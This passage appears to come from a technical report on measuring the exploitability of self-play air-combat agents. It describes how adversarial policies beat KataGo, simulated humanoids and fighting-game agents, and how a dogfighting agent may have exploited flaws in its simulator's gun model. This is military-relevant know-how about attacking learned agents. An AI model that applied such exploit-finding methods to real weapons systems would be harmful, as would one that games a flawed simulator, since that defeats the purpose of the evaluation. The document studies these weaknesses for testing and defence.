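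The result is a lower bound, because no exploiter can score more than the best response. If an exploiter wins 70% of its fights in a neutral match-up, the target's exploitability is at least 0.2. If it wins 45%, the target's exploitability could be anything from 0 to 0.5. A 45% win rate is also a sign of a poor search, since a copy of the target would have won about 50%.

Timbers and colleagues ran into this problem with their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. Their exploiter beat the chess agent saved after 50,000 training steps, but not the ones saved after 100,000 or more. The stronger agents still had weaknesses, as the full agent couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter failed because it started from a random network and had no wins to learn from. A dogfighting exploiter that starts by moving its controls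 at random would have the same trouble.

A plateau in an exploiter's score is equally hard to interpret, because the exploiter may have found the best response or settled on a mediocre tactic. Chai and colleagues assumed that each generation of their F-16 agent was an approximate best response once its reward had stopped rising.

The lower bound applies to the exploiter's true win rate, and luck can push the measured rate above the true one. Suppose a tester trains ten exploiters that each have a true win rate of 50%, and flies each one in 100 fights. The best of the ten will typically appear to win about 58%. Testing that exploiter again in new fights removes the bias. Larger samples reduce it. Holeček and Lisý evaluated each of their exploiters over 100,000 games, which would shrink the bias in this example to about a quarter of a percentage point.

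### Choices that change the estimate

No learning algorithm is the best exploiter for every target. Timbers and colleagues tested their algorithm, which combines learning with search, against three deliberately bad strategies whose exact exploitability was known, in a simplified form of no-limit hold'em. They compared it with local best response, an established method that looks a short way ahead using a rule of thumb written for poker. All figures are in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per game.

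| Target strategy | Exact value | Learning with search | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of one target's exploitability and almost none of the other targets'. Local best response was well suited to that target because the poker rule assumes an opponent who always calls.

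One improvement is to run several exploiters and keep the highest score. Holeček and Lisý train ten per seat, all with the same algorithm (PPO) but different random seeds, which protects against an unlucky run. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes a test with three exploiters, each with a different algorithm and starting point. Using different algorithms makes the exploiters more likely to find different weaknesses.

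The training budget matters as much. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day to attack an agent in a large board game. Holeček and Lisý gave every exploiter 3,000 training steps and caution that their figures can be compared only with others from the same budget. Even then, a comparison can mislead, because an agent whose flaw takes 20,000 steps to find will look safer in this test than one whose flaw takes 2,000, though the harder flaw to find might be worse.

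The choice of starting policy for the exploiter can solve the problem that Timbers and colleagues had in chess. They suggest pretraining the exploiter's network to predict the results of the target's self-play games. In air combat, a tester could start with a copy of the target, which would win about half its fights from the beginning and so have something to learn from. However, a copy may never move far from the target's tactics, so it makes sense to start other exploiters from scripted agents or imitations of pilots.

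An exploiter can also search faster if it has access to the target's outputs. In the chess and Go tests, the exploiter used the target's network to predict the target's moves while looking ahead. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains that when a fixed opponent's strategy is known, a program can find a best response in one pass through the possible continuations, instead of solving the game repeatedly. This kind of access makes the search easier but doesn't change the target's exploitability, since the maximum in the definition already covers every possible opponent.

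Exploitability depends on the exploiter's aircraft and sensors, because they define the game. If the exploiter flies a faster aircraft, the game's value is no longer 0.5, and a 70% win rate may just show that the aircraft is better. Restrictions on the exploiter's controls can also hide its opponent's weaknesses, as they can in a league. In *BVR Gym* (2024), an agent learned to win more long-range duels than it lost against a scripted opponent, which in effect made it an exploiter of that script. But it made only one decision every ten seconds and the software launched its missiles automatically, so it couldn't have discovered, for example, whether the script reacts badly when an enemy holds its fire.

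That study also used the same starting positions every time, so the result covers only that setup. Averaging over many starting positions can hide weaknesses in a few of them. Suppose an exploiter wins every fight from 10% of starting positions and half its fights from the rest. Its overall win rate is 55%, which gives an exploitability of 0.05, but an adversary who could choose the start would win every time. Ahuja (2026), in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, studies a version of this threat in which the adversary chooses the hidden starting conditions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) handles a similar issue in a poker-like bidding game by training a separate exploiter for each position in the bidding order. An air-combat tester could train separate exploiters for offensive, neutral and defensive starts.

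Errors in the scoring can matter more than all of these choices. *UC-PSRO* (2026) reports that self-play initially had about a tenfold advantage in exploitability in a simulation of opposing swarms. After its developers corrected the reward and the policies attempted the mission, the estimates were +0.24 for their self-play method and −0.39 for the comparison method, and both error ranges included zero. True exploitability can't be negative, so the negative estimate must come from chance, a weak exploiter or both.

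### What an adversary knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do, and the definition of exploitability includes a severe one. The best-responding opponent acts as if it knew the target's policy perfectly and had unlimited time to prepare, but during the fight it sees only what its own sensors show.

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the policy's structure and weights, and black-box if it has neither. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks kinds of access by how plausible they are. Access to the weights is the least plausible, then pairs of observations and actions, and observations alone are the most plausible. For air combat, the realistic cases might be:

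| The adversary has | What it can do | How it might get this |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's weights | Work out the agent's response to any situation, and train against it | Theft, or recovery from a wreck |
| A working copy it can't open | Train an exploiter in a simulator | Capture, or a copy sold abroad |
| Recordings of flights | Train an imitation and attack that | Radar tracking of exercises |
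| A few encounters | Change tactics between fights | Combat |

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an exploiter trained by playing against its victim doesn't need access to the victim's observations, actions or rewards. It does need practice against the victim, and *SUB-PLAY* (2024) notes that most earlier research assumed that the attacker could interact with the victim, that it saw everything in the environment, and that the victim's policy never changed. An air force that has only met an agent in combat lacks the first two advantages, though the agent's policy may be fixed.

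Recordings of an agent's flights might replace some of the practice against it. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) suggests that an outsider could infer a drone's navigation policy from the unencrypted position and velocity reports that aircraft broadcast to avoid collisions. But a fighter in combat has good reason not to broadcast these reports, and an imitation of its policy trained on ordinary flights may be wrong about the rare situations that an exploiter needs.

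### Worst case or plausible adversary

A tester could therefore measure exploitability in the worst case, or how much a particular kind of adversary would gain. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose an adversary has ten fights against each of two hypothetical agents. One always flies head-on. The other mixes its tactics perfectly, except for a rare flaw that would let an opponent win every time but takes an exploiter 100,000 simulated fights to find. The second agent is more exploitable in the worst case, but the adversary would probably gain more against the first because ten fights are too few to find the flaw reliably.

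Against the head-on agent, the adversary picks one of the three tactics at random in the first fight and wins half the time on average. It has then seen the head-on approach, so it sidesteps in the other nine fights and wins 70% of them. Its average win rate over the ten fights is 68%, which is 0.18 above the value of the game. Against the agent with the rare flaw, the adversary will almost certainly gain nothing.

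| | Worst-case exploitability | Expected gain over ten fights |
|---|---|---|
| Always flies head-on | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Mixes tactics, rare flaw | 0.5 | About 0 |

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses a related measure for poker, which divides a player's winnings against an opponent by what a best response would win. In this example, the adversary achieves 90% of the possible gain against the head-on agent.

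One reason to test the worst case is that every copy of an agent flies the same policy, whereas human pilots have different habits. An adversary that finds a trick can use it against the whole fleet until someone updates the software. The adversary also may not need access to the agent. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* observes that small disturbances designed to fool one policy often fool others trained for the same task. If manoeuvres transfer in the same way, which is less certain, an air force could train its own agent using published methods, look for tricks that beat it, and use them against the real one. A worst-case test also doesn't rely on the assumption that the adversary has only ten fights, which could be wrong.

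One reason to measure exploitability against a plausible adversary is that worst-case exploitability can't be measured in a flight simulator, so no one could show that an agent had met a limit on it. Worst-case exploitability also distinguishes poorly between agents. If the agent and the simulator are both deterministic and the start is fixed, a sequence of controls that wins once will win every time, so a single such sequence puts exploitability at its maximum. Timbers and colleagues make the same point about chess, where a strong player with one obscure weakness is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns.

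According to *SUB-PLAY*, exploiters are also highly specialised and give up general skill to beat one particular victim. Retraining the agent from time to time could make an adversary's trick obsolete before it gets much use. Removing every theoretical weakness may reduce performance in ordinary fights, as with the poker player that won only 30% of what was available from a weak opponent.

Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training it takes to exploit an agent, which serves both purposes. A military tester could give exploiters full access to the agent, record their win rates as they train, and repeat the test with less access. The full-access test is the best way to find flaws to fix, since the tester has the weights and the adversary probably doesn't. The restricted tests give a better idea of which flaws are urgent.

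The number of simulated fights is a poor guide to how long a human adversary would need to exploit an agent. A pilot may recognise after two fights a bad habit that an exploiter took 100,000 fights to learn to punish. Ding notes that the learning algorithm's capability limits exploiter tests, so the fighting-game software also lets people play against the trained agents.

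## What trained adversaries have found in self-play agents

An exploiter doesn't have to play well to beat a strong agent. In simulated wrestling, Go and a video fighting game, researchers have frozen agents trained by self-play and then trained opponents, called adversarial policies, only to beat them. One winning opponent in Go loses to human novices.

### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that another team had trained and released. The robots had trained in pairs for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, each against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, so they already had the protection of an opponent pool.

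Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of its target's training, and received a reward only for winning. It could play against the target without limit but had no access to the target's weights. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary self-play blocker won 47% of its games, while an adversary playing as the blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

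Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of their games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone didn't defeat the runner. Gleave and colleagues also hid the opponent from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical position instead of the real one. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. But the blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games.

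The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a humanoid that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than ordinary self-play opponents did. It did much worse still when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controlled fewer of the numbers its target observed, 15 joint positions instead of 24. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

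Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from nearly 90% to about 10%. A runner trained only on the adversary forgot how to beat the ordinary blocker. A runner trained on both kept most of that skill but lost to the ordinary blocker about ten percentage points more often than before. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first. But they now had to trip the runner physically, which Gleave and colleagues take as a sign that more rounds of retraining might help.

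### The attack on KataGo

These robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore chose a much stronger target, KataGo. This open-source program learned Go through self-play, using more than 15,000 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor. Before each move, it looks ahead through possible continuations. How much it looks ahead is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

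The adversary trained as follows:

1. It started from a random network and played whole games against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves.
2. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not read its weights.
3. It faced an early version of KataGo first, then later versions, then versions that looked further ahead. It moved up each time its win rate passed a threshold.

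The third step gave the adversary early wins to learn from, which Timbers and colleagues' exploiter lacked in chess.

The first successful attack on KataGo was close to a scoring technicality. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, it got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

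Researchers repeated the attack on a patched version of the Go program KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger just one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games when patched KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games against unpatched KataGo at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary used 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

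Human amateurs beat this adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who in turn beat amateurs. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts fewer such cycles among very strong agents, and Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against relying on that hypothesis. The result may also mean that KataGo, despite its lead over people, is still well short of perfect play.

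A human can carry out the attack unaided. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. On a public Go server, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo and four other programs.

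The adversary itself transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These win rates are still surprising because the adversary loses to amateurs.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

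*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table gives both studies' results against adversaries trained after each defence was in place.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| No early passing | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2023 network | 47% | 4,096 |
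| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different network design | 78% | 65,536 |

All the attacks in the table use some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack on the December 2023 network, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It plays as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. This adversary, trained with 6% of its target's training compute, won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it won less often when KataGo searched further ahead.

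In the nine-round defence, KataGo and its adversary took turns improving. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Each new version usually beat every earlier adversary when given at least 16 visits. But the last adversary still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo, even at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had never faced the intermediate versions, used less than 5% of the final KataGo's compute and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had made KataGo considerably harder to attack.

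KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, might evaluate the safety of a group of stones using a local rule that fails for large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It also lost to the ring attack. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an agent that plays only opponents with the same strength and reasoning may have little incentive to explore unusual positions.

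The variants of the ring attack look almost the same to a person and are equally easy to answer, but KataGo learned to answer the ones it had practised without learning the general idea. Training against any fixed attack took little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. The obstacle is finding those attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo. A search of the preprint server arXiv for work from 2025 onwards found no newer test of a defence for Go programs.

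### Leagues in a fighting game

KataGo trained against itself, whereas many air-combat agents train against pools or leagues. Wang and colleagues suggest that population methods might be more robust. Li and colleagues tested this in *Street Fighter II*, with both sides playing the same character. They started every method from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. They froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving.

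| Training method | Training steps (left-hand side) | Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Latest opponent only | 46 million | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Latest opponent, sides learning at different speeds | 51 million | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 million | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
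| PSRO | 176 million | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 million | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training and PSRO made the agent only slightly less exploitable than the starting policy. An exploiter would win about 50% of the time against a perfectly safe agent, but it won 94% of the time against the league agent. Neither method clearly improved on the two simpler methods, which used only the latest opponent. Averaged over both sides of the screen, the exploiter's win rate was between 92.5% and 94% for all four methods, and individual results varied by up to five percentage points between runs.

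The league agent was almost as easy to exploit as the agent trained against only the latest opponent, even though it was a much stronger player. On the left-hand side, its Elo rating was 600 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 97% of their games. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by crouching in defence and kicking low at the right moment.

These agents weren't especially strong. Most had lower ratings than the hardest built-in opponent, which was rated 1,395 on the left and 1,541 on the right. A league on AlphaStar's scale might do better, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the small leagues that most air-combat researchers can run than about large ones.

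Further self-play made an agent harder to exploit in Liar's Poker, a bidding game with hidden information. *Beyond Reasoning* describes exploiters trained against successive saved versions of the agent in a small three-player game. Their average reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced versions. Self-play may have removed weaknesses, or left only ones too hard for these exploiters to find.

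### Tests on agents that fly

Four searches of arXiv found no test in which anyone froze a leading air-combat agent and trained an adversary to beat it. A company or an air force may have run such a test without publishing it, or published it elsewhere. Pope and colleagues evaluated Lockheed Martin's agent against several opponents, but none had trained specifically against the finished version.

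The closest air-combat equivalent to a trained adversary is in Chai and colleagues' F-16 study, where the third generation of agents trained against the second, among others, and beat it in 84% of fights. If the starting positions favoured neither side, the second generation's exploitability was at least about 0.34. No fourth generation trained against the third, so the third was not tested in the same way. This can happen in any scheme that trains agents in sequence, because the developer keeps the last agent, which is the only one that no successor has trained to beat.

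In *VolleyBots*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train best responses to self-play policies for simulated drone volleyball to estimate the policies' exploitability. The method carries over to air combat, but a weakness found in volleyball might have no counterpart in a dogfight, because the drones affect their opponents mainly through a five-gram ball that crosses a net.

Drone racing is a tougher physical test but a less adversarial one. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports 64,000 simulated four-drone races among agents from five training methods. League-trained agents completed more of the course than the rest. Agents that had trained together as a group of four avoided one another almost perfectly, but when copies of one of them raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the course on average,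 because they had learned to avoid particular partners. All the opponents had trained to race well, and none had trained to make the league agent crash.

Some drone-racing methods calculate a best response during the race. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) notes that the computation this requires limits them to fairly low speeds, which is a reason to train an exploiter in advance.

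*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains a path-following controller for a small fixed-wing drone against an adversary that alters the drone's aerodynamics rather than flying against it. The resulting controller followed paths more accurately than one trained with random disturbances. This training makes a controller more tolerant of errors in the flight model but doesn't prepare it for an opponent who is trying to deceive it.

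The amount of training required is unlikely to explain why nobody has published such a test for air combat. The attacks on the humanoids and KataGo used roughly 3% and 14% as much training as their targets. At the same proportions, an exploiter for Heron's agent would train for between 120 million and 560 million steps, compared with the four billion quoted for the agent itself. A team that could train the agent could easily manage that. Lack of access is a more likely obstacle, since the tester needs a working copy of the agent.

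### From board games to air combat

Without a direct test, the case for expecting similar weaknesses in air-combat agents rests on an argument from the other games:

1. Self-play trains an agent only in situations that its own games reach.
2. An adversary can steer a fight into other situations.
3. Flight offers a great many of them.
4. In some of them, the agent will fly badly enough to lose.

It follows that exploits probably exist. The last premise often goes unstated, but the argument fails without it.

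The first premise is broadly right, but developers can start a practice fight from any combination of positions and speeds, so an agent can train in geometry that its own tactics would never produce. It still sees only what the opponents in its pool do from those positions. The Go results suggest that wider coverage may not be enough. By May 2024 KataGo had been practising ring positions for 17 months, and it still lost to a larger ring.

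How far the second premise holds depends on the game's penalties. Each pilot fully controls one of the two aircraft, which gives an adversary a lot of influence over the geometry. But an aircraft that abandons normal tactics may be shot down or drop below the hard deck before it gains anything. The rule against falling over had a similar effect in sumo. It ruled out the adversary's usual trick, so the adversary clearly succeeded against only one of three humanoids.

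Research on drones provides some evidence that unfamiliar flying can make an opponent defeat itself. Gavin and Bronz's pursuers, trained against a scripted evader, usually crashed when they faced the best learned evader. Neither had trained against the other. However, the pursuers had trained against only one opponent, so an agent trained against a varied pool should be harder to disrupt this way.

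The number of possible situations, the subject of the third premise, is weak evidence by itself. In Go, one stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Aircraft move continuously, so two nearly identical situations usually call for nearly identical controls, and a network can fill in the gaps between cases it has practised. However, the humanoids also moved continuously and still collapsed. A better reason for optimism is that walking is unstable in a way that flying a modern fighter isn't. The F-16's flight control system keeps the aircraft steady, so a confused agent wouldn't simply topple.

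The agent would fail abruptly in other situations. A one-degree aiming error determines whether the gun does any damage, a few feet of altitude determine whether the aircraft has broken the hard deck, and turning slightly late can cause an overshoot. An adversary could try to draw the agent towards any of these limits.

The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Opponents that moved at random almost never beat the humanoids outside the penalty shoot-out, so most unfamiliar situations were harmless, and an adversary had to search for the harmful ones. That search succeeded against KataGo and every fighting-game agent, but failed in chess against all but an early version of the program, and did poorly against the four-legged wrestlers. An aircraft's state takes only 12 numbers to describe, closer to the 15 that the four-legged adversary controlled than to the humanoid's 24. If the number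 of observations explains the poor results against the four-legged wrestlers, an easy exploit is less likely in air combat.

Air-combat agents, however, have little time to look ahead. KataGo became harder to beat as it looked further ahead, and with no look-ahead it lost every game to the ring attack. Lockheed Martin's agent sets its controls directly from its networks, so in this respect it resembles KataGo without look-ahead.

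Given these cases, an exploiter with enough simulated practice against a working copy of a leading air-combat agent would probably beat that agent well over half the time. The remaining objections concern whether the exploit would help a real adversary.

Short fights leave little time for an elaborate exploit. The ring attack takes most of a long game to set up, but Heron's agent often won at the first pass, so an adversary that needed two minutes to prepare would rarely get them. A simpler exploit could still work, because one or two choices may decide a short fight. If an agent always reacts to a head-on approach in the same way, an exploiter needs only the right response, and it has 500 decisions in ten seconds in which to find it. Long-range fights also last much longer.

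Another objection is that good tactics may not be enough to beat a better aircraft. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026) examines when the choice of policy changes the outcome of an encounter between spacecraft and when the vehicles' capabilities or information determine it. Neither side has a physical advantage when the aircraft are identical, and the adversaries in Go and wrestling had none either, since they placed stones under the normal rules and used the same kind of body as their targets. But an inferior aircraft might be unable to carry out a trick that works for an equal one, and a trick that relies on a simulator error wouldn't work in the air at all.

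The most serious objection is that an opponent would meet the agent only a few times, while the adversaries in these experiments had unlimited practice. The Go results partly answer this, because a person learned the ring attack from game records and used it against programs that the adversary had never trained on. Pilots might likewise learn a trick that their air force had found by attacking its own agent. Gleave and colleagues also point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so the enemy's agent would stay unchanged for long periods.

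That plan would work only if the two agents shared a weakness. The Go programs all learned in much the same way, but air-combat agents differ in their rewards, opponent pools and control methods, and nobody has published a test of whether exploits transfer between them. People had been playing KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before a trained adversary found it. An enemy that met an agent only in combat would probably miss a similar flaw.

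## Flaws in the simulator and the step to real aircraft

An agent that keeps winning simulated dogfights may have learned to fly well, or it may have learned something that works only in the simulator. It can exploit an opponent by finding a situation that one particular policy handles badly, as the ring attack did with KataGo, and this might still beat that opponent in the air. It can also exploit the simulator by finding a manoeuvre that works because the software gets the physics, the weapon or the rules of combat wrong, and this won't work in the air against anyone.

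### Why self-play hides simulator errors

Both aircraft in self-play fly under the same flawed physics, so the training results don't reveal the flaws. Suppose there are only two tactics, attacking head-on and turning early, and the simulated gun hits too easily at the merge. The head-on attack could then usually beat an early turn in the simulator but usually lose to it in real aircraft.

| | In the simulator | In the air |
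|---|---|---|
| Head-on wins against an early turn | 70% | 40% |
| Head-on wins against head-on | 50% | 50% |
| Exploitability of always flying head-on | 0 | 0.1 |

Turning loses in the simulator, so self-play drops it and settles on the head-on attack. Both sides then benefit equally from the simulator's overly generous gun model and each wins half the fights, so their win rates don't reveal the flaw. A newly trained exploiter wouldn't find it either, because it trains in the same simulator. Turning wins only 30% of fights there, though it would win 60% in real aircraft.

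A league can make agents exploit simulator flaws more, because a tactic that relies on false physics works against every member and the tournament selects for it. By contrast, an exploit of one opponent often fails against others, so a tournament tends to eliminate it. The adversary trained to beat KataGo, for example, loses to amateurs.

A human opponent in the simulator is only a partial check on whether an agent is exploiting the simulator's flaws. The pilot flies under the same false physics but with habits learned in real aircraft, so an error favours whichever side has practised with it. After the AlphaDogfight final, Colonel Javorsek of DARPA said the result didn't rule out the AI "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered (Verdict). He also told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust anything that exists only in simulation.

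### How the head-on attack won

The winning tactic was the obvious one to suspect of exploiting flaws in the simulator. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent turned towards its enemy at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. GTRI, one of the rival teams, describes facing the opponent and shooting as difficult and unusual among fighter pilots.

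Nobody at Heron programmed this attack. Brett Darcey told Overt Defense that the agents had become so good at ordinary manoeuvring that they could rarely get a steady shot at each other, and fights ended in draws. The agents that then rose to the top of the league opened with a head-on shot and tried to create another if the first one failed. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* describes the contest's basic scenario as two aircraft approaching head-on, so the opportunity for a head-on shot came at the start of the fight.

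The damage formula shows how much a single pass was worth. Two jets at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet per second, and cross the gun's whole range, from 3,000 feet to 500, in 1.85 seconds. An attacker that keeps its gun on the opponent until it breaks off at distance $x$ does total damage

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{1350}\int_x^{3000}\frac{3000-d}{2500}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{(3000-x)^2}{5000 \times 1350}.$$

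If each aircraft starts with a health of 1, which the scale of the formula suggests, perfect aim gives these results:

| Attacker breaks off at | Damage done | Share of the possible damage | Time left before the aircraft meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 0.15 | 16% | 1.48 s |
| 1,000 feet | 0.59 | 64% | 0.74 s |
| 800 feet | 0.72 | 77% | 0.59 s |
| 500 feet | 0.93 | 100% | 0.37 s |

A perfect pass therefore takes almost all of the opponent's health, and at speeds below about 370 knots each it takes all of it.

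These figures help explain why Lockheed Martin's agent lost the final. In a supplement to their paper, Pope and colleagues report that the agent seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to be better placed for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. The last 300 feet take about a fifth of a second and account for 23% of the possible damage. The Lockheed agent scored 7% more shots than Heron's, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It was usually shot down in the first exchange, which Heron's agent barely survived. When the Lockheed agent survived, it could generally get into the better position and stay there.

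Pope and colleagues suspect that their own training caused this, because it used a version of the simulator that differed in one number, giving both aircraft ten times the normal health. A perfect pass then removes only about 9% of an opponent's health, so giving up a little damage for a better position is sensible, but the same habit loses when health is normal. The agent also never saw its opponent's health, so it learned to let nearly beaten opponents go.

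### What the simulator left out

The simulated gun instantly damages whatever is in its cone, without modeling the bullets' flight. An F-16's cannon fires shells at roughly 3,400 feet per second, so even when the two jets are flying toward each other, a shell takes about 0.4 seconds to cross a 2,000-foot gap. In that time, a 9g turn carries the target about 25 feet off its original path, which is most of its wingspan. A real attacker therefore has to aim at the target's future position, but the simulator rewards agents for pointing at its current one.

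Aiming is also easier in the simulator because, at 1,000 feet, a target 17 feet from the centre line takes the same damage as one on it. Heron's agent had exact data on its opponent's position, which no radar or pilot's eye can supply.

Ammunition in the simulator appears to be unlimited, since Pope and colleagues list fuel but not rounds among the quantities for each aircraft. A real F-16 carries about 500 rounds and can fire them all in around five seconds. That is enough for two full head-on passes, so a limit would have made little difference to an agent that usually won on the first.

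Collisions are a more serious omission. Pope and colleagues don't list them among the ways a fight can end. At 500 feet the two aircraft are 0.37 seconds from meeting, and even an instant 9g pull would move one of them only about 20 feet in that time. If collisions carried no penalty, Heron's agent could keep aiming without risk until it reached 500 feet, inside which the gun does no damage. It did veer away afterwards, but with the gun no longer useful, it had reason to start its next turn even without a collision penalty.

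Human pilots train under rules that ban the whole manoeuvre. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), aircraft must normally stay at least 500 feet apart, and two that approach head-on must each clear to the right unless that would make their paths cross. An attacker must also break off any gun attack inside 9,000 feet if the aspect angle, measured from the target's tail, is more than 135°, which means the attacker is within 45° of the target's nose. The simulated gun reaches only 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot Heron's agent took was well inside the prohibited range. This edition is later than the contest, but the Center for Public Integrity describes similar limits on pilots at the time.

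### Simulator exploit or sound tactic

The rules exist to keep pilots alive in training, and they aren't evidence of whether the attack would work in war. Sandboxx News points out that an actual dogfight has no such limits. If pilots may not practise the attack, they also get little practice defending against it, so an enemy's uncrewed aircraft might use it successfully.

The missing bullet flight time also matters little when both aircraft are trying to shoot, because both must fly almost straight at each other, and a shell aimed at the opponent's nose will still hit it 0.4 seconds later. The delay would help a defender who gives up the shot and dodges. Banger lasted longest against Heron's agent when he manoeuvred hard to avoid the early passes, but he still lost. However much the gun model helped it, the agent had also learned to dogfight. Darcey says that when opponents declined the head-on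 pass and turned, the agent got behind them by ordinary manoeuvring and shot them from there.

Lockheed Martin's agent also learned to attack from the front, using a different reward and training method. This doesn't show that the tactic is sound, because both teams trained for the same simulated gun and would probably have found the tactic either way.

The case against the tactic is strongest on the value of survival. Ben Bell of Heron told Sandboxx News that if the agent saw a 51% chance of a kill going into a neutral merge, it would take it. Suppose a kill is worth 1, losing one's own aircraft costs $c$, and breaking off is worth 0. If one of the two aircraft will certainly die, attacking pays when the chance of winning, $p$, satisfies

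$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$, as in a contest that counts a win and a loss equally, any chance of winning above 50% is worth taking. An air force that values its own jet and pilot three times as much as the enemy's would want at least 75%. For a cheap drone worth a quarter of its target, 20% would be enough. An attack that looks reckless for a crewed F-16 could therefore be sensible for an expendable aircraft, even with the same physics.

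Adding collisions to the simulator wouldn't settle this by itself. *ACE* (Greco, 2025) is a thesis on self-play dogfighting that uses the same flight-dynamics software. It tries a strictly zero-sum reward that gives both agents nothing if both crash or both are shot down. Under that rule, a mid-air collision is no worse for an agent than if both had missed. The designer has to penalise mutual destruction separately, which makes the game no longer zero-sum.

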